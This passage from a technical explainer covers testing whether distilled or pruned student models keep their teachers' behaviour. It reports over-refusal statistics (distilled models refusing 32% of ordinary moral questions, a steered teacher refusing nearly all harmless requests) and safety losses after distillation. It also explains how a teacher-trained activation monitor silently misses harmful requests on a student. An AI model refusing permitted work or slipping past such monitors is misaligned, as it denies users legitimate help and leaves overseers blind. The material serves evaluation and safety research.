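At a confidence of 0.9, this gap is about 2.2, so the top answer can't change if compression changes each logit by less than 1.1. The copy may still be much less confident than the original. For some networks, the proof covered only inputs on which the original's confidence was at least 0.9999999, so the guarantee is very limited.

Proofs also take more computation as networks grow. For the common type of network that Teuber and colleagues study, checking either property is coNP-complete, so every known method can take exponentially longer on larger networks in the worst case. Their tests included aircraft collision-avoidance networks with five hidden layers of 50 neurons, where VeryDiff proved that outputs stayed within the margin in 150 cases and found counterexamples in 153. The largest networks tested classified handwritten digits and had three hidden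 layers of 1,024 neurons, or about 2.9 million weights, while a language model with 8 billion parameters is more than 2,700 times as large.

A proof over a whole region fails if even one input violates the margin, however unlikely that input is. *SimCert* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) instead certifies that at least a chosen share of the inputs in a region stays within the margin. The method calculates this share from bounds on the difference between the networks, and works for both quantised and pruned copies. The certified share can be far below the true share. In the paper's one-dimensional example, the method certifies that at least 23.6% of inputs are within the margin, but the same bounds imply that at least 78% are. The share also depends on how the tester weights the inputs. If every combination of pixels in a region counts equally, the result may not reflect the images that a camera produces.

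Researchers can prove claims about small parts of a transformer. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) uses a program called a solver to search a stated set of inputs for one on which a circuit and a short, readable program give different outputs. If the solver proves that no such input exists, the two match on the whole set. If a teacher's circuit and a student's circuit both matched the same program, they would also match each other on those inputs. However, the proof applies to a version of the circuit that uses exact arithmetic, while the running model rounds its numbers. Teuber and colleagues note a similar gap in current tools for comparing networks.

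### Choosing a test

These tests check for different things, so the others are still needed after a student passes one. Changing a chosen attribute can reveal failures that are neither in a random sample nor in a small region around known images, and comparing circuits can suggest which attributes to change.

| Test | What a pass can establish | What it can't establish |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample of requests | A limit on how often the models disagree on similar requests | Agreement on rare or new kinds of request |
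| Equivalence test of accuracy | That the difference in accuracy is within a stated margin | Agreement on individual answers |
| Model equality test | That the test found no difference in responses to the chosen prompts | That the models are the same |
| Attack near known inputs | That this attack found no large difference nearby | That no large difference exists nearby |
| Formal proof | That no difference exceeds the margin anywhere in the region | Anything about inputs outside the region |

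## What depends on faithfulness when the student is deployed

The tests an operator needs depend on what people relied on the teacher for. A company that sorts incoming mail may care only that as many letters as before reach the right department. A bank also needs the student's individual decisions to match the teacher's, because a customer who applies twice with the same papers and gets two different answers will want an explanation.

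| What has to stay the same | Example | What to compare |
|---|---|---|
| The overall score | Sorting mail | Accuracy, within a margin |
| Each individual answer | Decisions on loans | Both models' answers to the same applications |
| Behaviour on rare inputs | Warnings about drug interactions | Answers to a separate sample of rare cases |
| Refusals | A public chat service | Responses to harmful and to harmless requests, counted separately |
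| The validity of earlier safety tests | A model approved after months of expert testing | The student's own results on those tests |

### Losses that an average hides

If a group of inputs makes up a share $s$ of the total, and the student's accuracy on that group falls by $\Delta$, overall accuracy falls by $s\Delta$. A student that loses 40 points of accuracy on 1% of its inputs loses 0.4 points overall, which a developer could easily attribute to chance.

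Some of the first evidence that compression causes such losses came from image classifiers. In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) trained 30 ordinary networks and 30 more for each level of pruning, to separate the effect of pruning from chance differences between training runs. They tested whether accuracy on each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes changed by a different amount than overall accuracy did. They also counted the images whose most common predicted label differed between the 30 ordinary networks and the 30 compressed ones.

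| Compression | Overall accuracy | Classes with a significantly different change | Images whose usual label changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | | |
| 16-bit weights | 76.7% | 58 | 2,019 |
| 8-bit weights (fixed-point) | 76.5% | 119 | 2,093 |
| Half the weights removed | 75.9% | 170 | 2,193 |
| 70% removed | 75.0% | 372 | 3,073 |
| 90% removed | 72.6% | 637 | 5,136 |

The top rows are weak evidence. At the 5% significance level, about 50 of 1,000 classes would pass the test by chance, so 58 is barely more than expected. Storing weights at 16 bits hardly changes a network, which suggests that around 2,000 of the 50,000 images get a new usual label regardless of how the network is compressed. But heavy pruning has an effect well above these levels. The classes that lost accuracy relative to the average also lost far more than the others gained, so the loss was concentrated in a few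 classes.

The images whose predicted labels changed after pruning were already hard to classify. The unpruned networks correctly classified only 40% of the images that changed at 90% pruning, compared with 77% of all images. Hooker and colleagues asked 85 people to describe a sample of 1,230 images. About 44% of the changed images required a fine distinction, such as between a rock crab and a fiddler crab, compared with 9% of the others. For 20% of the changed images, the official label was wrong or the picture didn't show enough to settle it, compared with 9% of the others. So in some of these cases, pruning replaced one defensible answer with another. Such changes matter to a user who needs the same answers as before, rather than only accuracy.

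In a second study, the losses fell on people. Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020), in *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, trained networks to decide whether a celebrity in a photograph had blond hair. Removing 95% of the weights lowered accuracy from 94.7% to 93.4%. They report the change for each group as a percentage of its earlier error rate, from which the rates after pruning follow:

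| Group | All errors | Other hair wrongly called blond | Blond hair missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 5.3% → 6.6% | 2.7% → 3.1% | 22% → 30% |
| Women | 7.2% → 8.9% | 4.1% → 4.4% | 19% → 27% |
| Men | 2.4% → 3.0% | 0.9% → 1.4% | 63% → 68% |
| Young men | 2.3% → 2.5% | 0.8% → 0.9% | 60% → 66% |
| Older men | 2.5% → 3.7% | 1.1% → 2.3% | 67% → 72% |

Hooker and colleagues stress that the rate of false "blond" answers rose by about 50% for men and only 6% for women. But the increases were 0.5 percentage points for men and 0.3 for women, and the networks missed many more blond women after pruning. Whether pruning hurt men or women more therefore depends on the kind of error and on whether the increase is measured as a ratio or in percentage points. The comparison by age is clearer, since total errors rose by half for older men and by 8% for young men.

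They attribute the pattern to the rarity of blond men, who make up 0.85% of the training images, compared with 14% for blond women. If the test images have the same mix, a network that missed every blond man, instead of 63% of them, would lose only about 0.3 percentage points of accuracy.

A developer can check for this only if someone has labelled the groups, and often nobody has. Hooker and colleagues suggest ranking the images by how much the ordinary and pruned networks disagree, then having a person review those at the top. If 28 of 30 ordinary networks answer "blond" and only 10 of 30 pruned ones do, the counts differ by 18 for "blond" and by 18 for "not blond", so the image scores 36. Rare groups were over-represented near the top of the ranking. With one teacher and one student there are no counts to compare, but the inputs on which they disagree are still the obvious ones to review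 first.

These networks were pruned or quantised rather than distilled. The pruned networks were also trained from random weights and pruned during training, so none was a reduced copy of a particular original. The two studies show that a network with much less capacity can perform worse on rare cases while its average performance stays about the same.

### Students that became less safe

In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to make small models safer by training them on the refusals of a more careful one, OpenAI's o1-mini. They collected o1-mini's responses to about 28,000 adversarial requests in ten languages and trained three open chat models on those responses. GPT-4o then judged each student's responses to 3,150 harmful requests from another collection. The teacher responded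 unsafely to 3.1% of these requests.

| Student | Unsafe before training | After training on all responses | After training on simple refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 12.5% | 13.9% | 5.9% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.0% | 21.6% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 5.7% | 8.3% | 4.0% |

Llama's rise was within the variation between training runs, but the other two rises were not. Gemma was 1.9 points from its teacher before learning from it and 18.5 points away afterwards.

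The damage was also uneven across languages. Qwen3's unsafe responses rose by 1.7 points in Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese and by 6.1 points in Bengali, Swahili and Javanese, where it had been weaker already. A developer who tested only widely spoken languages would have seen the smaller figure. (Gemma got much worse everywhere, by 14 to 19 points.)

Zhang and colleagues offer several explanations. One is that the narrow training overwrote some of what the students already knew, including their safety training. All three students also got worse at school mathematics, with Llama falling from 70% to 63%. Another explanation is that students that see only the text of the teacher's responses may learn to engage with borderline requests without learning where the teacher would have stopped. A language model classed 57% of those responses as simple refusals and 33% as borderline, such as a careful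 answer about a violent period of history.

Removing the borderline responses made Llama and Qwen3 safer than they were at the start, which supports this explanation. But it also made the training set much smaller, and a random sample of the same size would have shown how much of the improvement came from the smaller training set. Mathematics scores stayed low with or without the borderline responses, so those responses can't be the only problem.

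Unsafe responses also rose in larger students, by 8.4 points in a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, 6.8 in a 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 and 0.9 in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3. The increase was large in Gemma models of both sizes, so the student's model family may matter more than its size.

### Trust measures that fell and rose

Safety in this sense is only one of the things people expect from a chat model. Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, compared reasoning models with ordinary chat models of the same family and size. Some of the reasoning models were students of a stronger reasoning model. Averaged over these students, the results were:

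| Measure | Chat models | Distilled reasoning models |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity score, neutral instructions | 17.7% | 20.3% |
| Stereotyped responses, neutral instructions | 4.9% | 10.5% |
| Correct moral judgements | 59.1% | 52.5% |
| Refusals to judge ordinary moral questions | 0.5% | 32.0% |
| Refusals on events after the models' training | 24.5% | 8.2% |
| Private details disclosed, protective instructions | 22.4% | 5.1% |
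| Private details disclosed, adversarial instructions | 96.5% | 49.7% |

The distilled models were more cautious in some ways and less cautious in others, so an operator would learn very little from averaging the results into one trust score. The models refused about 60 times as many ordinary moral questions, which they should have answered, but only a third as many questions about recent events, which they couldn't have known the answers to. They protected private details far better, though still not well. On a separate set of requests designed to draw out harmful responses, the safety score in the paper's summary fell from 80% to 20%.

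The comparison is with a chat model, not the teacher. If the teacher also produces stereotypes, a student that produces them has faithfully copied an undesirable behaviour. And if a developer builds the student from a model that never had the chat model's safety training, distillation can't have removed the behaviour that training would have added. An operator who is about to replace a chat model with a distilled reasoning model can use these results, but they don't show whether distillation preserved the teacher's behaviour.

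Kini and colleagues propose KL divergence from the chat model as a warning sign, since the models that diverged most tended to do worst. This pattern holds for one group of models, which were trained on written reasoning and did worse on most measures. (If another model wrote that reasoning, this is also distillation in the sense used here.) The pattern fits their distilled student less well. Its divergence was about 357 on the neutral toxicity prompts, where average toxicity hardly changed, and 27 on the moral questions, where refusals rose sharply. These divergences cover whole responses, so a student that writes at length can diverge a lot without saying anything worse.

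### Repairing a student after release

An operator who finds such a fault in a student that somebody else distilled can rarely repeat the distillation with better data, because the developer may not have published the data. Further training on good behaviour may damage other abilities. In *Repairing the Trustworthiness of Distilled Language Models*, Shubham, Vyas and colleagues (2026) propose a single weighted correction.

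They start from pairs of answers, one good and one bad, and a loss $L$ that falls as the student comes to prefer the good one. They also take 10,000 pieces of unrelated text as a substitute for the missing distillation data and estimate a matrix $G$, which measures how strongly the student's outputs on that text react to each change in its weights. With $\theta_0$ as the student's weights, the correction is

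$$\theta = \theta_0 - \beta\,(G + \lambda I)^{-1}\,\nabla L(\theta_0)$$

where $\beta$ sets the size of the step and $\lambda$ keeps it from becoming extreme. Take a student with two weights, a slope of 1 for each, $\beta = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 1$. If $G$ is 9 for the first weight and 0 for the second, the first moves by 0.1/10 = 0.01 and the second by 0.1. The repair falls mainly on the weight that ordinary text doesn't depend on.

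Shubham and colleagues tested six students, with 120 million to 1.2 billion parameters, on truthfulness and common moral judgements. Scores improved by 1.6% to 8.6%, and perplexity rose by at most 1.56%.

The percentages are hard to interpret because the scores are logarithms of odds and have no natural zero. For the largest GPT-2 student, the moral score went from −3.51 to −3.81 and the truthfulness score from 6.29 to 5.99. Both fell by 0.30, but the paper reports improvements of 8.6% and 4.8%. If these are natural logarithms, each repair cut the odds of the bad answer relative to the good one by about a quarter. Since lower is better, a truthfulness score of 5.99 suggests that the repaired student still strongly favoured the false answers.

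The paper describes these faults as regressions caused by distillation, but it gives no scores for the teachers, which may have had the same faults. Whatever caused the faults, the experiments show that one can nudge a small student towards better answers at little cost.

### Whether the teacher's safety tests still count

A developer who has tested a teacher would like the results to cover the student as well. Suppose the teacher is unsafe on 0.1% of requests, and the two models' responses are both safe or both unsafe on 99% of them. If the student is the unsafe one on the other 1%, it is unsafe on 1.1% of requests, 11 times as often as the teacher. When the rate that matters is very small, agreement has to be far closer than usual to be useful.

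Inferring the student's safety from the teacher's test result also gains the developer little. To measure how well the two models agree on the safety test, the developer has to run the student on the test requests and judge its responses, which already gives the student's own result. If a program can repeat a test, the developer should run it on the student directly.

The question is harder for tests that are expensive to repeat, such as weeks of work by specialists who try to get dangerous technical help from a model. Here the argument for counting the teacher's result goes:

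1. The specialists could not get such help from the teacher.
2. They failed because the teacher lacked the ability.
3. The student has no more ability in this area than the teacher.
4. So they could not get such help from the student either.

The third premise is plausible for a smaller model that learned from the teacher, and a quick knowledge test can support it. It isn't certain, because a student sometimes outperforms its teacher and developers often train the student further on other data.

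The answer depends on the second premise. If the teacher could have helped but refused, its good result rests on a disposition to refuse, and the Gemma student shows that such a disposition can survive poorly even when the student is trained on the teacher's own refusals. Hidden traits can also pass to a student through harmless-looking data. Evidence that a teacher lacks an ability therefore carries over to a weaker student much better than evidence that it declines to use one. A developer can't tell which kind of evidence they have from a test report that records only "no dangerous help obtained".

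None of this applies to a model that merely has a similar name to a larger model and a lower price. Unless its developer says that it learned from the larger model, it may have no teacher whose results could count as evidence about it.

Published reports often don't give buyers the student's own results. Kini and colleagues checked the reports on eight models or model families against their six kinds of trust measure. By their count, five covered safety, three covered stereotypes, and none covered toxicity, privacy, moral judgement or questions outside the models' knowledge. They found only safety covered for the students of DeepSeek-R1.

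### Monitors built on the teacher's internals

A monitor that reads the teacher's activations may also fail on the student, and the danger depends on whether anyone notices. A simple monitor multiplies the activations $h$ at one layer by a fixed list of numbers $w$, adds up the results and raises an alarm if the total passes a threshold $c$:

$$w \cdot h > c$$

If the student's layers are narrower than the teacher's, $w$ has the wrong length and the monitor won't run. That is inconvenient but safe, because somebody will notice. A student with layers of the same width is more dangerous, because the monitor runs on it without an error.

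Suppose the teacher's total is around 4 for harmful requests and 1 for harmless ones, and the alarm threshold is 3. If the student represents the same distinction at half the strength, its totals are around 2 and 0.5, so the alarm never sounds. To the operator, the student appears to have stopped receiving harmful requests. The operator can catch this by giving the student requests already known to be harmful and counting the alarms.

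When a monitor built for the teacher fails on the student, the method used to build it usually still works. *SafeSteer* (Hao Li, An and colleagues, 2026) finds the direction in a model's activations that goes with refusing by comparing the model's responses to 160 harmful and 160 harmless instructions. An operator could repeat that on a student in minutes, but only if the student has learned to refuse, a condition the paper states for its own method.

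A hand-made map of a teacher's circuit can take months to build. It helps researchers decide where to look in the student, but they still have to check every part again. Some parts may be missing, as the name-copying heads apparently are in DistilGPT-2.

### Departing from the teacher on purpose

A student shouldn't copy its teacher's faults, so the differences treated so far as risks can also be improvements. For example, the teacher in *SafeSteer* refuses nearly everything. Li and colleagues make it by adding the refusal direction to a chat model's activations at every token. When asked for an easy way to clean a showerhead, one of these teachers answered that cleaning a showerhead isn't safe.

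The student is a second copy of the same chat model, so this is self-distillation. It writes responses to 100 harmful requests, and training moves it towards the teacher's probabilities with the reverse KL divergence, but counting only a set $S$ of 50 tokens:

$$L = \sum_{j \in S} q_j \log\frac{q_j}{p_j}$$

To choose $S$, the method has the teacher refuse harmless requests and picks the tokens that the added direction most consistently makes more likely. These include "sorry", "illegal" and "unethical". The other tokens don't enter the loss.

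The unsafe responses below are averages over seven safety tests. Li and colleagues counted refusals on 805 harmless requests by searching for phrases such as "I cannot":

| Chat model | Unsafe, original → student | Harmless refused, original | Harmless refused, teacher | Harmless refused, student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 2.9% → 0.9% | 2.2% | 96.3% | 4.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.6% → 1.5% | 1.4% | 94.9% | 2.7% |
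| Llama 3.2 3B | 5.3% → 4.1% | 2.1% | 100% | 2.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 3.8% → 3.5% | 1.6% | 99.9% | 1.2% |

The students clearly did not adopt the teacher's blanket refusals. The two Qwen students became much safer, and the two Llama students only slightly safer. It isn't clear which part of the design prevented the blanket refusals. Training never showed the students how the teacher responds to harmless requests, and that alone might have been enough to prevent them. When Li and colleagues removed the 50-token limit, they compared mathematics and programming scores, which the limit had improved, rather than refusals of harmless requests.

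These students disagree with their teachers on more than 90% of harmless requests, which makes them very poor copies. This departure is intended, because the developers decided beforehand that the student should resemble the teacher on harmful requests and the original chat model on everything else. One can test each resemblance separately, with its own inputs, reference model and margin.

The students were supposed to handle harmless requests as the originals did, but they refused more of them. Of 805 harmless requests, the Qwen3 student refused about 32, compared with 18 for its original, and the Qwen2.5 student refused 22, compared with 11. These numbers are small, and counting refusals by searching for phrases will miscount some responses. Still, the refusal rate roughly doubled in both students, and the developers could see this only because they had compared each student with its original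 on these requests.

An unnoticed departure can also be an improvement, as when a student corrects some of its teacher's mistakes, but the operator should still find out about it. The caregiver-matching student, for instance, approved more of the unsuitable caregivers than its teacher did and overlooked fewer of the suitable ones, by 7.4 points in each case. If an agency has equal numbers of suitable and unsuitable caregivers, this change helps only when overlooking a suitable caregiver is worse than contacting an unsuitable one. That may well be true when a shift is about to go unfilled, but the agency has to judge that.
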